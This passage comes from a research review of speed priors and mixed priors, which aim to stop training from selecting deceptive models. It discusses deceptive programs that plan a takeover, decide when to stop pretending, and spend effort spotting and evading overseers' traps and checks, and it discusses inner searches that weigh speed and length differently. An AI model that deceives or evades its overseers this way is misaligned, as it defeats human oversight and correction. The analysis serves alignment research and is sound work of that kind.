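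In one formal result, data do this without limit, though the prior penalises memory instead of time. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes an agent on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent tries to maximise its reward for the current episode, which ends before the door opens. It plans with whichever model of the world is most probable given its prior and its observations.

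In one such model, the reward is the number the operator gives, while in another it is the number stored in the computer's memory, which someone outside might later change. Both could fit everything the agent has seen, but the second gives the agent a reason to influence the outside world. Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if, under that model, the agent's actions cannot affect the reward through the outside world.

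The proof assumes that every accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true model. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), an earlier version of the work, states that under this assumption, the probability that the agent eventually uses only benign models approaches one as the memory penalty becomes more extreme. The agent also learns to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor who takes over in some episodes. With unlimited data, then, a heavy penalty can exclude the dangerous models without making the agent incompetent.

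This is encouraging for mixed priors, but the result depends on the assumption about memory, just as the illustration depends on deception taking extra time. The theorem also describes what happens eventually, without giving the amount of data needed. A heavier penalty can lower the true model's prior probability, which loosens the bound on how often the agent needs its mentor.

### A logarithmic penalty

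Levin's logarithmic penalty is even less effective against deception on hard tasks. If deception takes 1,000 extra steps, it adds about 0.26 bits to the penalty when the task otherwise takes 5,000 steps, and about 0.0000003 bits when it takes 5 billion. The deceptive program's 100-bit saving in length outweighs the added penalty in both cases.

Developers could multiply the logarithm by a weight. On the easy task, the honest program then wins for weights from about 380 to 33 million. On the hard task with 1,000 extra steps, the weight would have to be above 350 million to exclude deception and below 3 million to exclude the table, so again no weight works.

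The weighted version has an advantage over a linear penalty if deception always adds a fifth to the running time. Deception then adds 0.26 bits before weighting, however long the task takes, so a weight of 10,000 works on both tasks, whereas a linear λ would have to change between them. But that weight is extreme by Levin's standard, since it makes a program 2^10,000 times less probable whenever its running time doubles.

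### Whether deception's extra time grows

There is no general answer to how E changes as tasks get harder. A complicated training goal may take longer to work out, but a capable model may already understand it for other reasons. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the translator's speed advantage could grow as the predictor grows, but only if the training questions are too hard for the imitator to reason about perfectly. Otherwise the imitator's running time stops growing while the translator's keeps growing.

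A hard task can even make the dishonest answer faster to find. The same report considers penalising the reporter for every part of the predictor's computation that it uses. This seems to help the translator, which can answer once the predictor has worked out that a robber takes the diamond, while the imitator also needs the prediction of whether people will notice. But if using each further piece of the prediction carries a very large penalty, a reporter that stops once the prediction shows either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is safe can beat one that continues until it shows whether the diamond is actually safe. When a robber has tampered with the camera but hasn't yet decided whether to steal, the reporter that stops early already answers that the diamond is safe.

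Shavit worried that training might find nested searches, each finding a faster one. Each level would favour working out a fact again over storing it, so the exchange rate between time and length might never settle. If each level cut deception's extra time to a tenth, three levels would raise the lower limit from 0.0001 to 0.1 on the hard task with a million extra steps, which would close the range.

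Shavit doubted that this would happen. If a deeply nested search can find a much better method, it isn't clear why the outer search couldn't have found it with a little more effort. A search would also have to detect, within a single episode, that the search inside it was doing better, and then switch to it. Shavit would have expected examples in nature or human development but couldn't think of any. The nesting also has to go on indefinitely to prevent the exchange rate from settling.

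These are good reasons to doubt unlimited nesting, but three levels were enough in the illustration. A stronger objection is that every level needs code. At 20 bits per level, five levels would use up the bits the deceptive program saves, unless the task requires the same nested search, so that the honest program has to contain it too.

### Stored conclusions and memory

Deception also takes less time if the model can store its conclusions. *Musings on the Speed Prior* points out that a deceptive model with a record of the training goal only has to look it up, so the time penalty applies to the lookup rather than to discovering the goal. Suppose the model spends its 1,000 extra steps once, writes down the result, and reads it in 20 steps in each of 10,000 episodes. Its average extra time falls to about 20 steps, and the lower limit on λ rises from 0.1 to about 5. The easy task still has a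 usable range of λ, but the hard task doesn't, because a usable range there requires deception to take at least 7,700 steps.

Carlsmith notes that if the model keeps this record in its weights, the stored conclusion starts to take up the same sort of space as a stored goal. A deceptive model that has to store what training rewards loses much or all of its advantage in length. Training might then keep the stored conclusion, because it produces good behaviour, and remove the goal that led to it.

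Memory outside the weights is harder to handle, because a prior over programs doesn't normally count what a program stores while running. Carlsmith suggests treating that memory as part of the model's complexity too, but says there may be important differences. Shavit thought there might be no effective speed prior in this case, since all of training becomes one long episode and the computation for a thought is spread over all of it. He advised against giving models memory that lasts between episodes.

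One reader thought a speed prior could still apply to a single long episode if it penalised thinking time per chess move, or per predicted word. This keeps the penalty well defined, but the model can still spread out its reasoning, for example by doing a thousand steps of deceptive planning over a thousand moves, one step per move.

Some of the reasoning is harder to store. A deceptive model also has to check whether it is safe to stop pretending, and Carlsmith observes that it may have to repeat this check because circumstances change. If memory removes most of the other extra computation deception requires, a time penalty may discourage deception mainly through this repeated check.

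### Raising the time budget in small steps

Shavit's procedure avoids choosing λ. It starts with a low limit on how often a network may run and slowly raises it. Within each limit, training's existing bias towards simplicity should select the simplest program that is fast enough. In the illustration, a limit between 5,000 and 6,000 steps allows the honest program but not the deceptive one.

The lookup table needs only 1,280 steps, so it fits under a much lower limit. The procedure therefore needs a performance test that the table fails, such as cases kept out of the training data, though a shortcut that passes the test would still get through. With such a test, developers would keep raising the limit until the honest program fits. The table's speed then gives it no advantage, because a limit doesn't reward finishing early, and the honest program is far shorter.

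*Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!*, by Paul Colognese, describes an idealised version that limits average computation and raises the limit slowly compared with the speed of the search. To save effort, developers could raise the limit quickly until they find a program that performs well, lower it slowly until they find none, and then raise it again even more slowly. Colognese hopes that for every misbehaving program, the search can also reach a copy that does nothing whenever the original misbehaves. He doesn't claim that the fastest successful program must be honest.

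The size of each increase in computation is a serious problem. In the illustration, if one run of the network takes 800 steps, the honest program needs seven runs and the deceptive one needs eight, so adding one run at a time separates them. If a run takes 2,000 steps, both need three, and the shorter deceptive program is selected. Colognese notes that the increase is proportional to the size of the network. A smaller network allows smaller increases, but it may be unable to learn the task however often it runs.

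On the hard task, where deception still takes 1,000 extra steps, the limit must fall within a window 1,000 steps wide at around 5 billion. Developers could find the window in about 23 attempts by halving the interval each time, instead of trying millions of limits in turn. But any attempt with too generous a limit may produce a deceptive model, and training that model further could preserve the deception. Developers would therefore have to train from scratch on each attempt, unless the order of events in training makes little difference, as Colognese assumes.

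*getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* describes the procedure as unlikely to work for large models and varied tasks. The procedure would probably take too much computing power to compete with ordinary training. Good performance is also a vague condition, and an honest program and a deceptive one might both first meet it at the same limit. This problem exists even on easy tasks, though a wider gap between the two programs' running times would make it less likely.

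### Average and maximum running time

A limit on the number of runs restricts a program's maximum time. Colognese prefers to penalise average time, because a limit high enough for the hardest task leaves spare time on easier ones. His argument covers any computation that doesn't help performance, including both planning a takeover and idling.

Suppose nine tasks in ten take 1,000 steps and the tenth takes 5,000. A limit of 5,000 steps leaves 4,000 spare on each easy task. A program can use 1,000 of these for deceptive planning without increasing its maximum time. Its average time rises from 1,400 steps to 2,300, so a penalty of λ bits per step of average time adds 900λ bits.

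Not every deceptive program can use the spare time. Even on hard tasks, where it has no steps to spare, Shavit's simple deceptive program has to work out what training rewards. A program can avoid this by storing the training goal, but that makes it longer than the honest one. The loophole is therefore most dangerous when the program can reuse on a hard task what it worked out on an easy one, or when developers accept some failures on hard tasks.

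A time limit high enough for a few very hard tasks leaves a lot of spare time on the rest. If one task in 10,000 needs 5 billion steps, the limit leaves almost 5 billion spare on each of the others. A penalty on average time still increases with the time spent on deceptive planning in each task.

But penalising average time rewards memorising the rare hard cases. In a million training cases, 100 are hard. Storing their answers takes 6,500 bits and cuts the average time by about 500,000 steps, so the prior favours storing them once λ exceeds 0.013. If the easy tasks use the same general rule, the program keeps it and still handles new hard cases. If the hard cases need their own code, training no longer requires that code, and the prior favours leaving it out. A linear penalty on maximum time would be worse, since it favours storing the 100 answers once λ exceeds about 0.000001.

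### Gates that never change

Circuit depth works like maximum time because it counts only the longest chain of gates. *Training Trace Priors and Speed Priors* (2022) gives the example of a circuit with a depth of 10. A calculation with a depth of 9, which could include deceptive reasoning, can feed straight into the circuit's output without making the circuit deeper. A depth penalty therefore does not favour removing it, even if the result never changes.

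The post compares this with a penalty on gates whose output stays the same throughout training. A deceptive model has to decide whether to stop pretending, and in the simplest case one gate outputs "no" throughout training and "yes" afterwards. The penalty favours replacing that gate with a constant, which is similar to Christiano's argument about small circuits. It doesn't penalise depth, so it doesn't favour replacing a long calculation with a lookup table. Harder tasks therefore don't create the same conflict with memorisation, although both penalties would favour removing the computation of collisions between particles that never meet in training.

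It is also easy to evade. The companion post, *Training Trace Priors* (2022), acknowledges that a model could make the decision in a different part of the circuit each time, so that every gate sometimes changes. This might take only a few extra gates, and it could happen without the model trying to hide anything. For example, a model might contain an interpreter, general machinery for running small programs, and loops of different lengths would then move the decision around the circuit. A commenter added that bad behaviour might not need any unused machinery. A model trained to add single digits may correctly add 10 and 2 by the same method, and deceptive behaviour could likewise come from applying familiar methods to new inputs.

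The penalty may therefore add a little protection to a mixed prior, though its author estimated the advantage at only a few bits. That advantage could shrink on harder and more varied tasks, because an interpreter is probably more useful there.

### Checks and the demand for cheap models

Developers can try to make deception take longer by adding checks during training. Colognese expects such checks to strengthen a speed prior, because a deceptive program has to spend computation avoiding them. On the hard task in the illustration, checks that forced a deceptive program to spend more than about 7,700 steps in every episode would reopen the range.

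Carlsmith finds it plausible that avoiding such checks could take a deceptive model a lot of effort or time, at least if it is only somewhat more capable than people. If developers set traps, the model has to tell real opportunities to escape from false ones. Carlsmith compares the model to someone planning a theft in a closely watched state where the police keep arranging fake chances to steal. If the model spends too much effort looking for traps, its performance suffers. If it waits too long, people have more time to make AI systems safe. But a model far more capable than its overseers might easily recognise their traps, in which case avoiding them would take little effort or time.

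*Eliciting latent knowledge* suggests comparing a reporter's answers across many inputs. The imitator would have to keep its answers consistent with answers to questions it hasn't seen, while the translator could just report what the predictor represents. In principle, this could make the translator much faster than the imitator. But Christiano and his colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, and that finding it would depend mostly on how people check the answers. If so, the imitator's extra work would eventually stop growing, while the translator's would keep growing with the predictor.

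Cost also favours speed, so Colognese thinks AI companies might need little persuasion to adopt speed priors. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger instead expects training to move away from speed and towards simplicity as companies look for better generalisation. He argues that they build larger models because more computation lets a model use a simpler algorithm, which generalises better.

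Cost will probably still matter even if he is right, but it makes developers weigh the price of each step against the value of a better answer, and neither depends much on how many bits a deceptive program saves. If answers to hard questions are worth more, developers will accept more steps and the effective λ will fall. On the hard task, where deception takes a million extra steps, λ needs to fall, but it has to stop between 0.0001 and 0.013.

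## September to December 2022: Whether the mixture carries over to searches inside the model

Developers can choose the exchange rate λ for the model they train, but they can't directly choose it for any search over programs that the model runs itself. The weighting inside that search determines whether the model ends up with an honest program or a deceptive one. Hubinger's 2019 construction exposed this problem for small circuits, and mixed priors have it too. A λ in the middle of the usable range helps little if the inner search weighs speed and length differently.

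The problem arises only if the model searches over programs. As Hubinger and colleagues argued, a time penalty discourages such a search, but a mixed prior might still favour one on varied tasks because it takes fewer bits to describe.

### Quick searches and short programs

*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) proves a precise version of the claim that quick searches favour programs that are easy to specify. A universal search like Levin's finds a solution 2^Δ times faster if the solution's description is Δ bits shorter. In the earlier easy task, the honest program takes 2,000 bits and 5,000 steps, and the deceptive one takes 1,900 bits and 6,000 steps. Levin's search would find the deceptive program about 2^100 times sooner, and its longer running time would reduce that lead by only a sixth.

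No real search could work through 2^1,900 programs, so a practical one has to rely on what the model has already learned. According to the paper, the logarithm of the resulting speed-up equals the amount of information that past data contain about the solution. The relevant length of a program is therefore the number of bits it takes given everything the trained model knows. If the honest program is five bits shorter than the deceptive one by this measure, the search finds it more than 30 times sooner, but it isn't clear which would be shorter.

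### A prior that reproduces itself

In September 2022, another researcher under Hubinger's mentorship described a summer of attempts to find a mixed prior that searches inside the model would inherit. He said that roughly none of them worked.

He started from the idea that a preference for fast searches produces searches that favour simple programs. But a preference for simple searches also produces some preference for speed, because the simplest way to test many programs is to run them all in parallel. Testing them one after another would require a list of the programs that never halt. There might therefore be a mixture of speed and simplicity that selects searches which favour the same mixture.

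He called this a fixed point, meaning a prior P* such that, among all programs that search for other programs, the one that scores best on P* also uses P* to choose between its candidates. He would have accepted something weaker, such as a prior that successive inner searches approach without reaching.

### The toy model

To make the problem manageable, he assumed that every inner search works by dovetailing, a simple way of running an endless list of programs in parallel:

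1. List all programs in order of length.
2. In each round, add the next program to the active set and run every active program for one step.
3. Stop when a program halts with a result that fits the training data perfectly.

A program that is k-th on the list and needs t steps finishes in about round k + t. Since each additional bit doubles the number of possible programs, k is roughly 2^l for a program of l bits. If the search adds a programs per round and gives each active program b steps, it selects the program with the lowest value of

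a × t + b × 2^l

This formula penalises length far more heavily than the linear mixed prior does. In the example above, the honest program wins only if a/b is greater than about 2^1,990.

The selection can also change abruptly. Suppose one program takes 10 bits and a million steps, while another takes 20 bits and 1,000 steps. With a = b, their scores are about 1.00 million and 1.05 million, so the search selects the 10-bit program. Raising a by five per cent makes it select the 20-bit program, which runs a thousand times faster.

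### Scoring the search itself

A fixed point also requires scoring each dovetailer (a search of this kind) by the same formula. Two dovetailers differ in length only because they store different values of a and b, and only the ratio matters. Storing it takes

log₂ a + log₂ b − 2 log₂ gcd(a, b) bits

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. The ratio 1:1 takes no bits, 2:1 takes one, and 100:99 takes about 13.3. The ratios 1:1 and 100:99 give almost the same inner prior, but because the formula uses the exponential of length, the length penalty is 9,900 times larger for 100:99.

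The running time follows from simple geometry. The number of active programs grows steadily, so the total work forms a triangle, with an area of about

(at + bk)² / (2ab)

This is smallest when a/b equals k/t, and the search then takes about 2kt steps. The best ratio therefore depends on where the solution is, which nobody knows before searching. A different ratio may also find a different solution. The researcher couldn't reach a general conclusion, but he expected the relation between outer and inner priors to change in large jumps. Only certain programs solve a given task, so not every mixture of speed and length is available, and the available programs probably change at each level of search.

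The difficulty extends beyond dovetailing. A slight change in the outer prior can make a completely different search score best, which changes the inner prior too. Many standard theorems that guarantee a fixed point require the inner prior to vary continuously with the outer one, so they don't apply here.

A fixed point could still exist, and in the toy model one sometimes does. Suppose the rest of the dovetailer's code takes 100 bits. Any ratio other than 1:1 raises the length penalty from 2^100 to at least 2^101. If the 1:1 search finishes in fewer than 2^100 steps, no saving in time can make up for this, so the 1:1 search selects another 1:1 search. But this holds only for solutions of up to about 50 bits, and the inner search still ranks programs almost entirely by length unless they run for an extremely long time.

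In the toy model, with the longer programs from the example, a dovetailer needs a ratio above 2^1,990 to find the honest program, and takes at least 2^2,001 × 5,000 steps. A dovetailer with a much smaller ratio finds the deceptive program in about 2^1,901 × 6,000 steps. The second dovetailer is a shorter program and runs faster, so it wins under every outer mixture, and no fixed point of this kind selects the honest program.

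This result depends on the deceptive program being 100 bits shorter in the language that the inner search uses. It also depends on dovetailing, which the researcher doubted would remain under a strong preference for speed. The December 2022 review of speed priors expressed the same doubt, because constantly switching between programs takes time and memory. A better-informed search might behave differently, perhaps by relying on lookup tables again, but the toy model is not enough to determine this.

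### Circuits that cannot reuse results

The researcher next looked for a prior that constrains every part of a program, so that the best solution to a collection of tasks would consist of the best solution to each. He proposed selecting the smallest circuit in which each gate sends its output to only one place. Such a circuit is shaped like a tree, although it can use each original input any number of times.

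He argued that a tree for several tasks must contain a separate branch for each, because no gate can belong to two branches. If one branch were larger than necessary, replacing it with a smaller one would shrink the whole tree. The smallest tree would therefore contain the smallest solution to every task, and the prior would carry over to all of them.

He called this a sketch, and it has a gap, because one branch can serve two tasks at different times. For example, a tree could take 16 digits and output either whether the number of ones is odd or whether it is even, depending on a 17th digit. Two separate branches and a switch between them need 513 AND and OR gates, but a single branch that flips the first digit whenever the 17th is 1 needs only 303. The argument therefore works best for unrelated tasks, whereas learning is most useful when tasks have something in common.

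Trees are also very inefficient. An ordinary circuit needs 60 gates to decide whether a 16-digit string has an odd number of ones. A tree needs at least 255 AND and OR gates, because it has to recalculate results instead of reusing them. For 1,024 digits, the figures are about 4,000 and over a million. One commenter suggested searching over ordinary circuits but penalising each for the size of its expanded tree. This would avoid building the tree, but it would still penalise reuse.

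The harm to generalisation could be worse. A circuit that compares several hypotheses with its observations needs separate gates for each one, so the penalty favours a circuit that considers very few. The researcher thought this probably ruled out generalisation altogether, though he left the question open.

### Making the final program's speed count

Another approach was to change what the penalty counts. Suppose an inner search tries n programs before it accepts one. It spends m steps generating each candidate, f steps running it and c steps checking the result. It then runs the chosen program for f* steps, so the total is

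n(m + f + c) + f*

With 1,000 candidates, m = c = 100 and f = f* = 5,000, the search takes about 5.2 million steps, and the final program accounts for 0.1 per cent of them. Each additional candidate takes 5,200 steps, so a program that saves 1,000 steps isn't worth looking for if it comes even one place later in the search.

The researcher proposed giving the model a tool that uses little compute to run a candidate on a training set and return its average loss. If using the tool added no steps, the total would fall to 105,000, and it would be worth trying up to ten more candidates to save 1,000 steps. But the final program would still account for less than five per cent of the total. Most of the remaining steps would go to generating candidates, so the penalty would favour programs that are easy to generate, which are likely to be simple.

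The tool can't be completely exempt from the time penalty, because a candidate that ran its own search inside the tool would then face no penalty. The proposal therefore applies a further discount at each level. A model might exploit a large discount by disguising other calculations as programs to test. Developers would also have to provide suitable training data for every subtask, which is difficult when nobody knows how the task divides up.

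His other proposal was to make the search explicit. The model would have two outputs, and the first would indicate whether it was answering the task directly or searching for a program. If it was searching, the second output would be a new program, which could likewise either answer or output another program. Developers could follow this chain to the program that gives an answer, and penalise only that program's running time.

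This fails if the next program receives the original input. The first program can then spend any amount of time finding the answer and output a program that returns it, so deceptive reasoning in the first program would go unpenalised. If the next program receives an unrelated input, the first program gets no information about the task, and there is little reason for it to search for a specialised method. The researcher didn't know what input would avoid both problems.

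Even with a suitable input, the earlier programs could become arbitrarily long and slow. If penalised lightly, they might search only a narrow set of candidates that excluded the fast ones. He thought it might be easier to guarantee only that each level's candidates include some fast programs than to require every level to use the same prior.

### What an average leaves unconstrained

A penalty on average running time applies to every part of a program, but it can be too weak to exclude deception in a part that rarely runs. Suppose a model handles 10,000 equally common tasks, and its inner search selects a deceptive program on one of them. If that program takes 1,000 extra steps, the average rises by 0.1 steps. At λ = 1, this adds a tenth of a bit to the speed penalty, so using one more bit of code to prevent the deception would increase the combined penalty on length and running time.

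The researcher also found that average-time penalties discourage programs from considering many hypotheses, which pushes them towards lookup tables. Penalising worst-case time instead leaves programs with spare time on easier tasks, which Colognese had warned about. Under either penalty, some part of the model could still have room for deception.

### The December 2022 review

The review pointed out that "the fastest program" has no meaning until someone specifies the machine. Its example is checking whether a string consists of some zeros followed by the same number of ones. A one-tape Turing machine can repeatedly cross off half the remaining zeros and ones, checking each time that the total left is even. With 1,000 of each digit, this takes ten rounds and about 40,000 steps. With a second tape, the machine can copy the zeros and match them against the ones in a few thousand steps.

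The choice of machine matters for whether the mixture carries over, because an inner search may run its candidates on an interpreter inside the model. The outer penalty counts steps on the developers' hardware, while the inner search counts steps on the interpreter, so the two counts can rank the same programs differently. The review found no measure of speed that stayed the same on all machines, and set the problem aside.

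Its main proposal was to penalise the final program directly by locating the point where the inner search starts to run it. Developers would pause training, make a temporary copy of the model, and train the copy to give a good answer that differs from the original model's, within a slightly lower time limit. If this makes the copy stop before running the final program and return its previous best answer, the difference in running time shows how long the final program takes. Developers would add that time to the original model's penalty. If there is no inner search, the method reduces to an ordinary speed penalty.

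Locating the starting point takes up to log₂ f* + 1 extra training runs for each calculation of the penalty. For a final program of 5,000 steps, that is about 13 runs, so a million calculations would need about 13 million. The method also assumes that retraining the copy leaves the rest of its search unchanged. A deceptive program could divide itself into two parts to create a false starting point. Randomly varying the time limits might expose this, but safety would then depend on outwitting a deceptive model, which the review treated as undesirable. It presented the scheme only as evidence that a solution might exist in principle.

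The review also described a failed approach that involved changing the training data. Developers would sometimes give the model part of a solution, hoping that it would learn fast methods for the rest and combine them on full tasks. But the model might use those methods only when given part of a solution, and still search on full tasks. Some tasks also don't divide into easier parts, and an unfamiliar task might have no suitable fast method.

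### Finding the best program may be intractable

Both the outer selection and the inner search have to find programs with low penalties, and finding the lowest may be extremely hard. The review based its argument on a 2020 theorem by Santhanam, which implies that private-key encryption cannot be secure if one of his conjectures is true and an efficient method can find minimal circuits. A training method that efficiently and reliably found minimal circuits would meet the second condition.

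Hirahara's 2022 paper *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* gives a more direct result for incomplete tables, which resemble training data because they leave the answers to some inputs open. It proves that finding the smallest circuit for such a table is NP-hard under randomised reductions. If an efficient method existed, efficient randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Minimising program length plus running time, which corresponds to a mixed prior with λ = 1, is NP-hard in the same sense.

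An earlier proof for circuits relied on the exponential time hypothesis, roughly the claim that some problems require trying nearly every possible answer. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved this hypothesis. According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), the two researchers who first proposed it were helping to organise an independent review. Hirahara's proof doesn't depend on the hypothesis. In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira still describe learning with unrestricted polynomial-size circuits as intractable if cryptographic conjectures hold, though they consider efficient methods more likely for narrower tasks.

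Hirahara showed that even approximating the best program is hard, to within a factor that grows slowly with the size of the table. In the example above, the honest program's penalty at λ = 1 is 7,000 and the deceptive program's is 7,900, so a method that only guarantees a penalty of at most twice the minimum could return either.

These are worst-case results, and ordinary tasks may be much easier. They also don't prevent training from finding programs that work. In one of Hirahara's constructions, Gaussian elimination easily finds a rule that fits the data, while deciding whether a short program can express such a rule is NP-hard. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that training has found the program its prior ranks highest. The same limit applies to a search inside the model, so the mixture probably won't carry over exactly.

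### Whether simplicity carries over any better

In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger defends speed priors by arguing that simplicity priors may have the same problem, because the simplest search algorithm need not measure simplicity the way the outer prior does. Dovetailing, for example, has short code, but its choices also depend on running time. The defence is fair as a comparison between priors, but it doesn't help a mixture that excludes deception only within a certain range of λ.

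The inner search may not need to inherit the outer search's exact weighting, however. On the easy task, the usable range of λ spans a factor of about 175,000, so the inner search could use a very different value and still be safe. On the hard task, where deception takes a million extra steps, the range spans a factor of only about 130. Developers would need a limit on how far the inner weighting can differ from theirs, and evidence that the inner task has a usable range. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a limit or a proof that a useful fixed point exists.

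Hubinger later concluded that a prior that reasonably rules out deceptive models was out of reach, and that circuit priors would not rule them out. He became more optimistic about experiments. A critic replied that these priors were irrelevant to deep learning, because training adjusts the parameters of a circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed. This is a strong objection to an outer time penalty on a network that runs once per answer, since the network takes equally long whatever its weights are. The objection is weaker for models that can run repeatedly before answering, because their inner searches can find programs that need different numbers of runs.

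## 2022 to 2026: Memorisation and time limits in trained neural networks

Researchers can limit how many layers a network has, how often it may run and how much reasoning it may write out. This lets them check whether pressure to compute less makes real networks memorise, as the lookup-table argument predicts for programs. A clean test would give a network plenty of room to store answers, cut its running time in stages, and see whether it starts relying on stored answers. Most of the relevant experiments limit something other than running time, usually the number of parameters.

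### Double descent

In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger argued that experiments on double descent already count against speed priors. Double descent is a pattern in how test error, the error on unseen data, changes with network size. As networks get larger, test error first falls, because very small networks can't capture the structure of the data, and then rises as networks start to fit accidents of the training set. It peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network first fits every training example, and falls again beyond that size.

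*Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes the standard demonstration, which uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 15 per cent of the training labels deliberately wrong. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports CIFAR-10 test accuracy of about 27.6 per cent near the threshold and 72 per cent for a far larger network. The gap was much smaller on handwritten digits, with accuracies of 95.4 and 96.9 per cent.

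At the threshold, a network has only just enough parameters to fit the data, so it can do so in very few ways. A larger network can fit the same data in many ways, some of which generalise well. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) adds that networks beyond the peak can be more compressible than smaller ones that fit about equally well, which makes parameter count a poor measure of description length.

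Hubinger argued that larger networks need more computation, so choosing the fastest network that fits the data means choosing the smallest one, which is right at the peak. *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* raises the same worry about starting with a small network and enlarging it until it performs well.

A commenter on Hubinger's post objected that these experiments vary width, the number of units in each layer. Units in the same layer work in parallel, so networks of the same depth have about the same speed. The objection is right if speed means sequential time, but not if it means the total number of operations, because doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the multiplications. Hubinger's argument therefore still applies to circuit size, which reflects the total number of operations. This is a problem because he considered circuit size the best way to avoid having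 to choose λ.

It isn't clear how much double descent matters for large models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it generally doesn't appear when researchers measure how language models improve with size, perhaps because ordinary practices such as stopping training early remove it.

### Depth instead of width

Hubinger's own reply in defence of speed priors was to propose penalising depth. Studies of scaling had found that networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well, so developers could penalise depth heavily without losing much performance. He acknowledged that this defends only speed priors based on circuit depth or maximum running time, not those based on circuit size or average running time.

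In *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2020) trained image classifiers of up to 100 layers on 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, varying the depth while keeping the width fixed. Every network fitted the training data. As depth increased, test loss fell to a minimum and then rose. They found the same curve with a mathematical model of infinitely wide networks, which removes the effects of width and random starting weights.

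So a depth penalty can improve generalisation until it pushes the network below the best depth. The classifier experiments are only an approximate test of the lookup-table claim. At a fixed width, each extra layer also adds parameters, and nobody checked whether the shallower classifiers relied on stored answers. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so they wouldn't expose a shortcut that fails when conditions change.

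### Memorising and generalising circuits

Shah, who had raised the lookup-table objection in 2019, later helped lead a study of networks that contain both a stored table and a general rule, *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023). They trained one-layer versions of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Networks trained on tasks like this often show grokking. They fit the training examples early but do badly on new ones, then suddenly get the new ones right after much more training.

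Their explanation is that the network learns a memorising circuit quickly and a generalising circuit slowly. A circuit here is a mechanism inside the network, not a set of logic gates. Training also includes weight decay, which penalises large weights. The memorising circuit needs larger weights to store each additional example, but the generalising circuit doesn't. Above a critical amount of data, the generalising circuit can therefore give equally confident answers with smaller weights, and training gradually shifts the network towards it.

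To check this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and others on so much data that over 95 per cent of the output's strength came from the general rule. At a given level of confidence, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the data grew, while the generalising ones did not. They also predicted that a network could lose the rule after learning it. When they continued training perfectly generalising networks on a small enough part of the same data, test accuracy fell to nearly zero.

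The size at which this happened didn't depend on the strength of weight decay. This is expected because the same penalty applies to both circuits, so strengthening it doesn't change which is better. In a mixed prior, λ weighs two separate quantities, so changing it can change which is better. Near the critical size, at least six of 200 runs ended with a mixture of the two circuits, and one of these reached 83 per cent on new examples.

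The experiments support half of the argument about mixed priors, that a table needs more resources as the data grows while a rule needs the same amount. They don't test the other half, because they limited the size of the weights, not computing time. Both circuits ran in the same single layer, so memorising was no faster. The explanation is also incomplete, as Varma and colleagues say, because grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay.

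Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers of different widths on half of all possible questions in division modulo a prime number. Small networks generalised at once, although they had far more capacity than they needed to memorise the answers. Only larger networks memorised first.

Song and Ye explain this as a race between learning the rule and memorising the answers. They measured how long networks took to memorise an equal amount of random data. It took about 15 passes through the data when the data filled two per cent of a network's capacity, and about 3,100 when it filled half, so larger networks memorise the same amount of data sooner. From these measurements they predicted that for primes above about 168, networks of any size would not consistently memorise before learning the rule, and none did at 197 or 199. They measured training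 time and used only two-layer networks, so their results provide little evidence about a penalty on running time.

### How much a network can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage by training transformers on random strings, which have no patterns to generalise from. The networks stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits for such estimates. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at most 2 bits per parameter for an adapter, a small set of weights added to a finished model, though the true capacity may be higher.

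Depth made little difference to how much a network could memorise per parameter. At one width, Morris and colleagues measured 3.65 bits per parameter with one layer, 3.99 with two, 3.78 with four and 3.89 with eight. So a shallow network can hold a large table, and cutting layers wouldn't prevent memorisation if the number of parameters stayed the same. This is consistent with the lookup-table claim but doesn't test it, because random strings contain no rule that the network could learn instead.

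With real text, the networks memorised until they reached capacity, then began to replace details of individual examples with general patterns. Double descent also began when the data exceeded their capacity. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters that learned from about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly 1/2,000 of that text. At that scale, the limit on description length rules out a full lookup table, however fast it would be.

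Memorisation is much more feasible during training for reasoning, because this stage uses far fewer problems. Storing 3,200 numerical answers of 20 bits each takes 64,000 bits, which would fit into fewer than 20,000 parameters. Recognising the questions might take several times as many more. This is also the stage at which developers most often penalise computation.

### Penalising steps and tokens

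Methods for penalising computation differ mainly in what they count. Adaptive computation time (2016), which *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) credits to Graves, lets a network set its own depth. The network repeats a step until its stopping signals add up to one, and the loss includes a penalty for the steps taken. PonderNet (2021) treats stopping as random. It minimises the average error over the possible stopping points, plus a penalty that keeps the distribution of stopping times close to a chosen one.

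Early exit gives some of a network's hidden layers their own outputs and penalises answers from later layers. Colognese points out that this allows much smaller increases in computation than repeating a whole network does. A penalty that is too small creates no real preference for speed, while one that is too large makes the network stop before it has done the necessary work. He suggests starting with a high penalty and lowering it until performance is satisfactory.

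Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so developers can penalise length in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model produces. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, train a model to maximise the average of

1{correct} × (1 − α × σ((length − mean) / s))

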